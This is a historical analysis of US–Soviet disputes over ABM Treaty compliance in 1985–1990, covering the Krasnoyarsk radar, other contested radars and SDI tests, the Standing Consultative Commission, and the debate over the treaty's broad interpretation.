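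The term "material breach" comes from Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). A breach is material if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". When one party to a bilateral treaty commits such a breach, the other may use it as grounds for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it.

Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, sent him a staff paper on the options that declaring a material breach would add (attached to the *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). The United States had already declared a violation, so it could respond in any way the treaty permitted. It would have to declare a material breach to go beyond the treaty's limits. Article XV already allowed it to leave the treaty on six months' notice, so the main new option was to suspend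 some of the limits while remaining a party.

Reagan's advisers argued on 6 July about whether to declare the radar a material breach, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Those in favour reasoned that the construction already completed had reduced the United States' warning time. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defence, said that if Reagan would not act on this violation, no future president would act on any. Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviet Union to a burglar, who has still committed a crime even if he climbs back out of the window. William Webster, the director of the CIA, agreed that the breach was material but took no position on whether to declare it.

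General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on, because its characteristics would be unknown until then. This argument was weak because the rule was meant to give early warning. Other officials raised better, practical objections. Max Kampelman, a senior State Department adviser, called "material breach" "magic words" that would signal an intention to withdraw. John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, said the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to build defences quickly if the treaty collapsed. Paul Nitze expected the Soviet side to use the Vienna Convention's procedures to delay any American response for years, and he thought allies and many senators would object.

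The biggest difficulty was that the administration had no plans to use the freedom it would gain by declaring a material breach. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and Powell told the meeting that they were "kind of short" on military programmes to offer in response. His staff warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing could look weak. Graham wanted to escape the treaty's limits, and Meese suggested deploying the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence research programme. But Graham admitted that his approach needed full funding, which Congress had not supported.

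News of the meeting soon leaked. On 11 July, the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988) reported that key agencies had backed the accusation by three to two. Later that month Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms control official, publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States kept to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that the threat of an accusation had prompted the offer. The threat may have affected the timing, but Karpov's terms closely matched the last-resort position that Soviet officials had written down eight months earlier.

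The White House wanted the radar torn down "with no strings and no deals", as its spokesman put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Must Dismantle Radar Site Unconditionally, U.S. Says*. The Soviet condition was also harder to meet than it sounds. The two governments were already negotiating a period in which neither would withdraw from the treaty, and Shultz told Shevardnadze in September that its length should be easy to settle. But they disagreed about what each side could do during that period, including which missile-defence tests the treaty allowed. A US promise made in return for dismantling the radar would have raised the same disagreement.

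Reagan chose a compromise in *National Security Decision Directive 312*. The United States would not declare a material breach at the review but would warn that it might do so later. The Pentagon would prepare a list of possible responses by 1 November, in case the Soviet Union resumed construction or still refused to correct the violation.

### The failed review of August 1988

William Burns, who now headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation to the review in Geneva. His instructions, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, were to get the Soviet Union to demolish both radar buildings and blow up their foundations. He could forward new Soviet proposals to Washington, but he had to reject a trade for the radars at Thule and Fylingdales, and he could not accept a joint statement suggesting the treaty was working effectively.

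Karpov was more flexible in private than in the formal sessions. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review reproduces daily messages to Powell from his staff. At lunch on 24 August, Karpov told Burns that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested restricting its beam so it could only track objects in space, and letting American inspectors confirm the change. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said the Soviet Union might have to destroy the radar, and would then expect a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the ABM Treaty. Three days later he asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way.

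By 30 August Karpov had retreated, saying that he had no instructions authorising destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He then suggested that the two countries might run the radar together to track objects in deep space. Washington told Burns to refuse, because joint operation would leave the radar standing and would not restore the lost warning time. The review ended the next day without agreement. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) repeated that Washington would have to consider declaring a material breach.

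Edward Ifft, an American arms negotiator in Geneva, thought the two sides had missed a chance. In his September message to Washington, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, he recommended doing "the obvious thing" and drafting a Soviet commitment to dismantle the radar at the same time as a positive joint statement about the treaty. Washington had moved towards this on 30 August, when it indicated that such a commitment could make a positive statement possible. But if Karpov really lacked authority to promise to destroy the radar, better drafting would not have been enough. Ifft also reported that some American delegates were gleeful about the failure.

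Yuri Roslyakov, a Soviet official, was franker with Ifft about the obstacles. He called the radar a "stupid mistake" and said that those responsible were dead. He said that Gorbachev was not to blame and that the Soviet side would not accept a solution that humiliated him. Roslyakov also wondered whether it would be better to settle with the next American administration. Webster had predicted in July that Moscow would respond to a declaration of material breach by waiting for Reagan's successor. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, so the threat of such a declaration had only a few months to work.

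### How much of the radar had to go?

In a speech in Krasnoyarsk in September, Gorbachev proposed turning the radar into a space centre run jointly by the two countries. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz in Washington later that month. He said that scientists from several countries would work there and that the Soviet Union would remove any equipment that broke the treaty. He asked why anyone should destroy a radar that science could use. According to the State Department record of the talks, Shultz answered that "the existence of the radar was the problem". If it still worked, the Soviet Union could convert it back.

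The proposal made the two governments discuss how much destruction would count as compliance, a question they had mostly avoided. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, Nitze and Timbie gave Shultz two tests. The site had to lose its early-warning capability, and nothing left there should allow the Soviet Union to rebuild faster than the treaty's negotiators had expected in 1972. By those tests, both antennas and the buildings that supported them had to be removed. Power supplies and support buildings might stay, and Shultz had no objection to the Soviet Union salvaging the electronics.

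Karpov offered less when he met Burns for breakfast in New York on 27 September. According to Burns's account, the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988), Karpov proposed removing only the face of the transmitting antenna. He argued that the radar would be useless without its transmitter and that the receiver could still serve space research. He said the Soviet Union had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" on the site and that any dismantling faced considerable opposition at home. Burns asked what would stop the Soviet Union from reinstalling the missing parts. His rule of thumb was that restoring the radar should take at least as long as building it from scratch. Karpov's proposal failed that test because both buildings would have remained.

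In October the Soviet government transferred the radar to its Academy of Sciences. It also revived its demand for changes to the two Western radars, a demand Karpov had largely dropped during the review. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*) that the issue had become one of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to make.

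Gorbachev met Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush in New York in December. When Shultz asked about a recent speech, Gorbachev confirmed that he had used the word "dismantle", and said he wanted to make life easier for the next president. Reagan's aides concluded that Gorbachev had offered nothing new, because handing the radar to scientists did not remove it. On 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that he had no time left to declare a material breach. The entry appears in another State Department *Editorial Note*, on his final weeks.

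### Why Moscow gave way in 1989

The Soviet Union dropped its conditions in September 1989, when Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that it would dismantle the radar unconditionally. Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker the same month that the radar would be completely dismantled. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported in May 1990 that dismantling had begun.

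American firmness helps explain the terms of the settlement. Washington refused every trade and held up START, which made the unfinished radar a growing burden on the Soviet Union. A deal involving Thule and Fylingdales in 1985 might have stopped construction sooner, but it would have left the radar standing and rewarded the violation. Firmness does not explain the timing, though, because Shultz had already demanded dismantlement in October 1987. The threat to declare a material breach explains even less. It lapsed when Reagan left office, and Ifft noticed no concern among the Soviet officials he spoke to just after the review collapsed.

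Gorbachev's wish to save the ABM Treaty and reach a strategic arms agreement better explains why the Soviet Union conceded at all. Shevardnadze gave both reasons in his speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*. He was answering critics who said the government had forgotten Soviet interests, so he had reason to stress the benefits. But the 1987 paper supports him, because it had already considered exchanging the radar for ten more years of the treaty. The change of president probably made the concession easier, because Gorbachev could give Bush a fresh start instead of surrendering to Reagan's ultimatum. This fits both Roslyakov's remark about waiting and Gorbachev's own comment in December.

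The evidence about civilian control of the Soviet military is more mixed. Shevardnadze implied that the armed forces had misled the country's leaders, who needed time to learn "the whole truth" about the radar. Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 paper himself. Karpov's reports of opposition in Moscow are plausible, but a negotiator also benefits from making his government seem hard to persuade. Yazov, the defence minister, had signed the paper that listed dismantling as a last resort. Military resistance may well have slowed the settlement, but these documents do not show that civilians had to overcome opposition from the high command to reach it.

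Shevardnadze did not withdraw the Soviet charges against the United States when he admitted the violation. He told parliament that correcting it gave the Soviet Union "the legal and moral right" to demand a clear answer about the American radars in Greenland and England.

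## Which other radars and tests were disputed, and how did those disputes end?

The two governments argued about several radars and missile-defence tests, including the radars in Greenland and England. Most of these disputes ended without either side admitting a violation. The accused country stopped the activity, explained it, or carried on until the other stopped pressing the complaint. The Standing Consultative Commission worked best when the accused country could easily change its behaviour and the other could see the change. It was much less useful when they disagreed about what a sensor or laser could do.

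### Air-defence radars at Sary Shagan

In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence noticed that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, was operating during ABM tests at Sary Shagan, a test range in Soviet Kazakhstan. Article VI forbade testing such equipment "in an ABM mode", but the treaty did not stop either country from using ordinary radars to measure a test flight or keep the range safe. From outside, a radar recording a test looked much like one being tested against warheads.

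The United States raised the matter in the commission, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The two sides did not agree on a rule until 1 November 1978, when the two commissioners initialled the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. It defined "tested in an ABM mode", which the treaty had not done.

The State Department summarised the definition of "tested in an ABM mode" in its secret instructions for the 1988 treaty review. An interceptor met the definition if it had been fired at a strategic ballistic missile, whether or not it hit. A target rocket counted as a strategic missile if it flew like one during the part of the flight used in the test. A radar met the definition if it tracked such a missile while working with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor, but not if it only tracked the missile.

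This definition was narrower than the American criterion of 1972, which measurements alone could meet. The Soviet Union, which had never accepted that criterion, accepted the new definition. The two countries also agreed not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time.

Radars that only measured tests remained exempt. However, in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978), the American commissioner recorded an understanding that phased-array radars of this kind with a potential above three million could be located only at the agreed test ranges. His Soviet counterpart used the same words in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978), so neither country could build such a powerful radar elsewhere and call it test equipment.

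The ban on simultaneous testing depended on timing, which the other side could check more easily than purpose, but it still left gaps. After further American complaints, the two sides agreed on the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding Related to Paragraph 2 of Section III* (1985). Neither country would launch strategic missiles towards a test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment was operating there. They made an exception for protecting aircraft or the range, but a country that used it had to report and explain its actions.

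In 1988 the United States was still objecting to two Soviet practices that the 1985 understanding did not cover. The Soviet Union sometimes ran ABM radars while it launched air-defence missiles, and sometimes ran ABM and air-defence radars together with no missile in flight. By early 1990 it had said it was willing to stop. President Bush's administration nevertheless said in its compliance report that February that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the treaty. The administration also acknowledged that it knew of no violation of the 1978 definition, so the charge was based on the American criterion, which Moscow had never accepted.

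The military risk was also small. A 1978 US government report concluded that the SA-5 would need much more testing, of a significantly different kind, before it could work as a missile defence.

### The radar parts at Gomel

The dispute at Gomel, a city in Soviet Belorussia, concerned two types of ABM radar that the Soviet Union had tested legally at Sary Shagan. The larger, known in the West as Flat Twin, came in modules that crews could assemble on a prepared site in several months. The smaller, Pawn Shop, fit in a container the size of a van. In early 1987 the Soviet Union dismantled radars of both types. Later that year American intelligence found parts of a Flat Twin and a Pawn Shop container near an electronics plant at Gomel. Another Pawn Shop container had been moved to a site near Moscow. Soviet officials said the parts were for civilian use.

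Gomel was neither a permitted ABM site nor a test range. Before American inspectors had seen the equipment, the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of starting to deploy ABM radars there. The treaty did not define "deploy", so the two sides could dispute whether dismantled parts counted. According to the State Department's instructions, the American case relied mainly on a pedestal that the Soviet Union had built at Gomel for the Flat Twin. The United States regarded this as the start of deployment, whether or not the radar worked. It also pointed out that the 1978 statement barred such radars outside the permitted places, whatever their function, so a civilian purpose would not have made a deployed radar legal.

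The pedestal was reasonable grounds for suspicion, since a plant would hardly need one just to get spare parts, but it was weak evidence of a missile defence. An American team visited in December 1987 and reportedly found the radars in pieces. Even the administration doubted that the Soviet Union meant to defend Gomel with them. Sidney Graybeal, who had led the American side in 1970s talks on dismantling radars, compared the case to taking an American radar back to its manufacturer and leaving it there in pieces.

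The Soviet Union continued to deny a violation but offered in October 1988 to destroy the radar parts at Gomel. The two governments agreed on procedures in December, the Soviet Union destroyed the parts that winter, and American inspectors confirmed the destruction. The treaty required neither inspection. The United States had accepted the first inspection on condition that it set no precedent, which later helped it refuse Soviet visits to American sites. Gomel was much easier to settle than Krasnoyarsk because the Soviet Union was giving up old radar parts rather than an expensive new building.

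The United States had worried about these radars for years, because Article V banned mobile land-based ABM components. In 1975 the Soviet Union moved a Flat Twin from Sary Shagan to Kamchatka within months, whereas earlier ABM radars had taken years to build. The Soviet Union said Kamchatka was also a test range, and the dispute led to an agreement on how to designate such ranges.

The two governments never agreed on whether the radars were mobile. During the treaty negotiations, the American side described mobile systems as ones designed to move frequently. In 1978 the American government judged that the Soviet system did not meet that description, because a single site would take about half a year to build. The Reagan administration later called the radars a potential violation, based on much the same facts. The issue mattered less after the Soviet Union destroyed the Pawn Shops and apparently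 abandoned the programme.

### American radars in Greenland, England and Norway

The two sides largely agreed on the facts about Thule and Fylingdales but disputed what the treaty allowed. The United States already had early-warning radars at both sites in 1972, some with fixed antennas and others with rotating dishes. In July 1983, the same month that analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar, the US Air Force ordered a large phased-array radar for Thule. It began operating in mid-1987, with two faces that together covered 240 degrees. Construction of the Fylingdales radar, which was to have three faces and cover every direction, began in 1989.

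The Soviet Union charged that these were new early-warning radars outside American territory, and so violated Article VI(b), which required such radars to be on the territory's periphery. Soviet officials also made this argument privately, in the 1987 leadership paper that the National Security Archive translated. They added that both radars resembled Pave Paws, a type of American early-warning radar that they considered similar to ABM radars. This argument was weaker, because any large radar that detects warheads at long range shares features with an ABM radar.

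The United States argued that Article VI(b) restricted only radars deployed "in the future". In the State Department's view, the article protected the existing early-warning sites, not just the equipment that stood there in 1972, so replacing that equipment was not a new deployment. The treaty expressly allowed each country to modernise its ABM systems, and the Standing Consultative Commission had agreed on rules for doing so. Its *Agreed Statement Regarding Section III, Paragraph 5 of the Procedures*, for example, gave each country a year to finish dismantling an ABM radar that it was replacing. It would have been odd to let the two countries renew their ABM radars but not the warning radars that both considered useful for stability.

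The treaty allowed ABM radars to be replaced but gave no similar permission for early-warning radars, which weakened this defence. Agreed Statement F was a bigger problem because it specifically restricted large phased-array radars, and the old radars at Thule and Fylingdales were not phased arrays. The United States was installing the kind of radar that the treaty controlled most tightly, at places where it could not have built a new one.

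The US Air Force had told Congress in April 1980 that it had decided against phased-array radars at Thule and Fylingdales, partly because of "potential ABM Treaty conflicts". Among the treaty's American negotiators, Gerard Smith, Raymond Garthoff and John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, concluded that the new radars were probably violations, while Graybeal defended them. On a scale from 0 for full compliance to 100 for the clearest violation, Rhinelander gave Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70.

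The wording of the treaty favoured the Soviet charge against the two American radars. The charge was weaker on the purpose of the rule, because radars in Greenland and England could do little to help a nationwide defence of the United States. American officials also complained that the Soviet Union was replacing its old warning radars with phased arrays. But apart from the one at Krasnoyarsk, the new radars stood on the Soviet periphery, so the treaty allowed them even without a special right to modernise.

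Neither side changed its legal position. By 1990 the Thule radar was running and the Fylingdales radar was under construction, and Shevardnadze was now asking for inspections instead of dismantlement. In February the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit both sites.

The Soviet Union also questioned a radar at Vardø, in the far north-east of Norway. According to a message in the State Department's editorial note, Soviet delegates at the August 1988 review "expressed concern" about the new radar, which had started operating in 1987. They said its emissions were close to those of ABM radars the United States had tested at Kwajalein, its test range in the Pacific. The complaint surprised the White House staff, who were still trying to identify the radar. State Department officials told the US delegation not to mention it in reports because it was sensitive.

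Article IX banned ABM components outside each country's territory, so the Vardø radar was illegal if it was an American ABM radar. Agreed Statement F would have exempted it if it tracked objects in space. The 1988 message is evidence that the Soviets suspected missile defence, but not that Washington claimed the radar was for space tracking, as some accounts say. That part of the accounts may refer to a later stage or a later radar.

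### How a missing capability kept SDI tests legal

SDI was meant to lead to the kind of nationwide defence that the treaty banned, but its managers promised to keep each test legal. Under the narrow interpretation, Article V banned field tests of any air-based or space-based device that could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar, but not of an "adjunct", which only assisted one of these components. The Department of Defense could therefore defend a test by showing that the device lacked something a real component would need. The department itself judged whether its programmes complied, using definitions it had not agreed with the Soviet Union.

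The Federation of American Scientists' *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987) explained why such claims were hard for outsiders to check. In 1972, satellites could pick up a radar's signals, and other sensors could follow an interceptor and its target. But a telescope can track a warhead without emitting anything, so an outsider may not know whether the telescope took part in a missile-defence test. The treaty also set a numerical limit for radars but not for telescopes.

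The **Airborne Optical Adjunct** was a Boeing 767 with an infrared telescope for tracking warheads and decoys. Because it was air-based, Article V would have banned testing it if it could replace an ABM radar. Early descriptions by the SDI Organization, which ran the programme, suggested that it could. The aircraft was to find targets at long range, track them, tell warheads from decoys and pass the results to a radar on the ground, much as the Safeguard system's long-range radar had done.

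After critics questioned the test, the organisation told Congress in 1988 that the telescope could not find an "uncooperative" target or keep following it using its own measurements. It also cited the telescope's small field of view and the computers' limits. A year later, the organisation was planning upgrades that would let the telescope follow targets using its own measurements. Soviet satellites could see the aircraft and perhaps its flights, but they could not measure the telescope's field of view or examine its software. In 1988 the State Department told American delegates not to name the programme and, if necessary, to say that the sides should discuss only past tests that the other side could observe.

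**Zenith Star.** In this planned test, a satellite would have fired a powerful laser at rockets. The original design combined a laser of about two megawatts with a mirror four metres across. Its expected brightness, the power it could concentrate into a narrow cone, was about 10¹⁸ watts per steradian, the unit used for the size of a cone. Dividing this by the square of the distance gives the intensity on a target 500 kilometres away:

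10¹⁸ W/sr ÷ (500,000 m)² = 4,000,000 W/m²

That is roughly 4,000 times as intense as bright sunlight, and enough to destroy an unprotected missile hundreds of kilometres away if the laser could hold its aim. The Department of Defense argued that the laser could not destroy missiles fast enough to stop a real attack. But an interceptor destroys only one missile, so a laser could substitute for an interceptor without being able to stop a whole attack. The department also said that the batteries would last only half an hour and then need a day to recharge, but the laser could still be a weapon with that limit.

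The laser's slow turning speed was a better argument, because a laser that cannot keep its beam on a missile cannot destroy it. However, the Soviet Union could not have confirmed this limit without inspecting the satellite, or known how easily engineers might remove it. The department also argued that the test was not "in an ABM mode" because the target rockets would accelerate downwards, whereas missiles in an attack accelerate upwards. If that were enough, either country could have avoided the 1978 definition by using targets that accelerated downwards. In 1990 Zenith Star was still a plan, and the SDI Organization had decided to fly a smaller laser first.

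The SDI Organization wanted to deploy small interceptors called "brilliant pebbles" in orbit. Because Article V banned testing space-based interceptors, the organization planned to test them by launching them from fixed sites at Kwajalein and having them hit their targets while falling back to Earth. The interceptors would operate in space but never enter orbit, which the Soviet Union could easily have checked by tracking their flight.

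The Department of Defense accepted that this was not enough, because field-testing a complete prototype of an interceptor designed for orbit would still be illegal, even from a launcher on the ground. It therefore planned to leave out the interceptor's main rocket and rely on the launch rocket for nearly all the speed. From the way the interceptor moved, Soviet sensors could probably also have detected that the main rocket was missing. But the interceptor's own sensors would guide it to the target without an ABM radar, so they arguably replaced that radar. If an interceptor gained this ability, the 1978 statement required the two countries to discuss how to define a test, but as of 1990 the United States had refused to do so.

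The State Department had already applied similar reasoning to Queen Match, a programme that launched infrared sensors from the Alaskan island of Shemya to observe Soviet missile tests. The department noted privately that the sensor worked "while temporarily in space" but counted as fixed and land-based because of its launcher. In August 1988, the Soviet Union asked to inspect the site, and the American delegation had instructions to refuse.

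Whether an earlier test, Delta 180, complied with the treaty depended on limits that were easier to observe. In September 1986 one American satellite struck another that was firing its rocket to imitate a Soviet missile. The United States said that this was not a test in an ABM mode because both vehicles were in orbit, and that their relative speed was too low for intercepting real missiles. The interceptor satellite reached about three kilometres per second, while operational weapons were planned to reach five to ten. The Soviet Union could track both satellites and estimate their speeds, but it could not easily verify the American claims about their sensors. It reportedly complained in the commission after the test.

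The United States sometimes defended a test by arguing that the device was an ABM interceptor. In 1983 and 1984 it tested an interceptor built partly from old Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union accused it of giving nuclear missiles an ABM capability. The United States replied that the new missile was an ABM interceptor, tested legally from a fixed launcher at an agreed test range. This claim was easy to check because the launcher's location and type were visible.

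Brent Scowcroft, who became President Bush's national security adviser, proposed a simpler standard in 1988: "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?" Zenith Star would almost certainly have failed it. American officials had charged the Soviets with a violation over a pedestal and some radar parts at Gomel, so they would surely have objected to a Soviet laser firing at rockets from orbit.

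### Two verdicts on the commission

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence, said in 1985 that the commission had failed to resolve any significant compliance issue and called it an "Orwellian memory-hole" for American concerns. In 1979 Graybeal, its first American commissioner, had called it "an effective forum" for raising and resolving compliance questions. Neither man was neutral, since Graybeal was partly assessing his own work and Weinberger's department ran the missile-defence programme that the treaty restricted. They were also judging different periods, and the Krasnoyarsk dispute began after Graybeal's remark.

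The disputes of the 1970s support Graybeal's view. Besides the Sary Shagan case, the commission dealt with American suspicions that the Soviet Union was digging missile silos forbidden by a separate agreement on offensive weapons. Soviet officials explained that they were building command posts, and eventually laid out pieces of the structures where American satellites could see them. The Soviet Union complained about American shelters over ABM launchers, which could have interfered with satellite monitoring. The United States answered that the shelters did not affect the count because it had already acknowledged what the launchers were.

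Some explanations settled a complaint only temporarily. In 1975 the Soviet Union suggested that Cobra Dane, a large phased-array radar on Shemya, was an illegal ABM radar. The United States replied that the radar monitored Soviet missile tests, an exempt purpose, and the Soviet Union dropped the subject. The Soviets raised it again in 1984 in response to the Reagan administration's public accusations of Soviet cheating.

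Weinberger's claim was too broad. His own government had reported in 1982 that, in every case the United States had raised, the Soviet Union had either stopped the activity or provided information that eased American concern. The Krasnoyarsk radar supports his claim much better, since the two sides raised the issue of the radar repeatedly without result.

By then the United States was also less willing to use the commission for technical problems. In the 1988 instructions, the State Department told the review delegation to avoid technical discussions and to argue that the commission did not need to hold its second session that year. Article V banned "rapid" reloading of ABM launchers. The delegation was to complain that the Soviet Union had reloaded one in much less than a day, but not to discuss what either side meant by "rapid". American officials had some reason to fear that technical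 talks would distract from Krasnoyarsk. But the commission had no power to rule, so it could not settle what "rapid" meant if one side refused to discuss it. The Reagan administration did see a need for such bodies, and created a similar one for its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles.

| Dispute | What was ambiguous | What the other side could check | How it ended, or stood in 1990 |
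|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radars at Sary Shagan | Whether they were measuring ABM tests or taking part | When radars and missiles were operating | The first activity stopped; agreements followed in 1978 and 1985; the Soviet Union offered to stop the rest |
| Radar parts at Gomel | Whether parts and a pedestal counted as deployment | The parts themselves, during inspections | The Soviet Union destroyed the parts without admitting a violation |
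| Thule and Fylingdales | Whether a new type of radar at an old site was a new deployment | Location, design and construction | The United States kept the radars and agreed to Soviet visits |
| Vardø | What the radar was for | Its radio emissions | The 1988 review ended without a settlement |
| Delta 180 | Whether a satellite firing its rocket counted as a missile | Orbits and speeds, but not sensor quality | The United States had completed the test before the Soviet complaint |
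| Airborne Optical Adjunct | Whether a telescope could replace an ABM radar | The aircraft, but not its computers or field of view | Testing continued |
| Zenith Star | Whether the laser could replace an interceptor | Any firing in orbit, but not the limits on turning or batteries | The test was still a plan |
| Lofted brilliant pebbles | Whether a ground launch made the test legal, and whether the sensors replaced a radar | The flight path, but not the full ability of the sensors | The United States planned the tests and refused to discuss the definition |

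## What did the broad interpretation claim, and does the evidence support it?

The Department of Defense argued about turning speeds and fields of view to keep its tests within the narrow interpretation of Article V. On 6 October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the article's ban on testing did not cover devices based on new technology, such as lasers and particle beams. Under this broad interpretation, the United States could develop and test such weapons anywhere, including in orbit, but could not deploy them.

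The evidence is strongly against the broad interpretation, which conflicts with the wording of Agreed Statement D, with what both governments said before October 1985, and with what Nixon's officials told the Senate in 1972. The negotiating record also favours the narrow interpretation, but it leaves some doubt about how clearly the Soviet negotiators committed themselves.

### How the claim arose

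The argument was circulating before the administration adopted it. In April 1985, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, which called the treaty ambiguous about newer technologies but conceded that some remarks by American officials supported a more restrictive view.

That autumn Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, studied the question in about two and a half weeks. He consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Paul Nitze, and did not draw on the earlier work of the government's own arms control lawyers. Officials from several agencies discussed his analysis on 4 October. Two days later Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the treaty "approved and authorized" the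 testing and development of systems using "new physical concepts" and ruled out only their deployment.

McFarlane's announcement surprised Secretary of State George Shultz, and the public record does not show whether McFarlane had cleared it with Reagan (Harbour 1989, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*). The next day, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, Nitze reminded McFarlane that officials had until then told Congress and America's allies the opposite. He considered the law "ambiguous" but saw no need to press the point, because the traditional reading allowed the whole planned five-year, $26 billion research programme. The memorandum refers to McFarlane's appearance "yesterday", so it came too late to prevent the announcement, although some later accounts place Nitze's advice before the broadcast.

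On 14 October Shultz called the broad interpretation "fully justified" but said that SDI would keep to the restrictive one. The administration announced this conclusion before finishing the legal work. More than a year later, in early 1987, Sofaer, its chief lawyer on the subject, told the National Security Council staff in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* only that the work needed for a final decision on the "legally correct interpretation" was "substantially advanced".

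Sofaer's analysis was hasty but could still be right, and he developed it in a 1986 *Harvard Law Review* article and in further studies for Congress.

### The argument at its strongest

Sofaer began with Article II, which defines an ABM system by its function and then lists the components of 1972 after the words "currently consisting of". In the passage of his article that Harbour quotes, he argued that an ABM system had to both serve the stated function and consist of "the type of components that existed 'currently'". On this reading, a laser weapon would meet only the first condition, so Article V, which restricts "ABM systems or components", would not cover it.

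He found support in Agreed Statement D, which deals specifically with systems "based on other physical principles". If Article II already covered future technology, Article III would already ban its deployment and the statement would be redundant, a result lawyers try to avoid when they interpret a treaty. *Weighing the Evidence* (Holmes and Weinrod, 1987), a later Heritage Foundation paper, makes this its main textual argument. It adds that the drafters wrote "develop, test, or deploy" when they wanted to restrict all three activities, as in Article V, whereas Agreed Statement D restricts only deployment.

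The statement also refers to systems "created in the future". Nitze noted that both governments took the word "create" to include research, development and testing. It would be odd for a treaty to provide for the creation of laser weapons if it banned the steps needed to create them.

Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee went further in a summary that Senator Mitch McConnell placed in the *Congressional Record* (McConnell 1987, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*). They also cited the second paragraph of Article V, which bans launchers that reload rapidly. The staff inferred that the drafters of Article V had only missiles in mind, because the paragraph does not mention lasers, which can fire again without reloading.

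Finally, Sofaer argued that Soviet negotiators, who had resisted American proposals to limit unknown technology, never accepted a ban on testing it. If he was right, the United States was observing a limit that the Soviet Union had not agreed to. The staff also cited a principle of international law that an ambiguous text should not be presumed to give up part of a country's freedom to defend itself.

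### A laser in orbit

Suppose a government wants to build a satellite with a laser that can destroy missiles in flight.

On the narrow interpretation, the satellite is a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", so it is an ABM system under Article II. Its laser is a component because it performs the function of an interceptor. The satellite is in space, so Article V bans developing, testing or deploying it. Article III permits only interceptors, launchers and radars at designated places on the ground, so it also bans deploying the satellite. Agreed Statement D does not change how the treaty applies to this satellite.

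Under the broad interpretation, the laser satellite is not an "ABM system" as Article II defines it, because it has no interceptor missile, launcher or radar. Articles III and V therefore do not cover it, since they apply only to ABM systems and their components. Only Agreed Statement D applies. It requires the two countries to discuss and agree on limits before either deploys the laser, but it does not restrict testing.

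| Activity | Narrow interpretation | Broad interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research on the laser | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developing and testing it in orbit | Banned by Article V | Allowed |
| Deploying it in orbit | Banned by Articles III and V | Banned by Agreed Statement D unless both countries agree |
| Developing and testing a fixed laser on the ground | Allowed at an agreed test range | Allowed anywhere |
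| Deploying a fixed laser on the ground | Banned by Article III unless both countries amend the treaty | Banned by Agreed Statement D unless both countries agree |

The two interpretations differed only on development and testing, but both mattered a great deal to SDI. Holmes and Weinrod explained that, under the narrow interpretation, engineers had to keep a laser in the laboratory, make it too weak for missile defence, or fix it to the ground at a range such as White Sands in New Mexico. The broad interpretation would let them fire lasers in space under realistic conditions and test powerful ground-based lasers with orbiting mirrors to redirect the beam.

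The broad interpretation would also remove any limit on numbers. If a government put twenty of these satellites into orbit and called them all test models, it would forbid them only if they counted as "deployed". The two sides could dispute what that word meant, as they did at Gomel, and twenty test lasers could destroy missiles just as effectively as twenty deployed ones.

### Does the text allow it?

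In its ordinary reading, "currently consisting of" describes the systems of 1972 without limiting the definition to them. Harbour argues from grammar that a phrase set off by a comma in this way adds information about the thing already named. If a city defined its crossing service as "a service to carry passengers over the river, currently consisting of three ferries" and later replaced the ferries with a cable car, the cable car would be part of the service. The word "currently" implies that such changes are expected, and a drafter who wanted a closed list would have had no reason to include it.

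Sofaer replied that the rest of the treaty used "ABM system" and "components" in contexts where the parties clearly meant the technology of their own time. Harbour accepts that this is true of some provisions, such as Article III's limits on the number of launchers and interceptors at each site. But those provisions name the devices they regulate. The same point also answers the argument about rapid reloading. That rule is about launchers, so it naturally does not mention lasers, and it does not narrow the more general words "ABM systems or components" in the paragraph before it.

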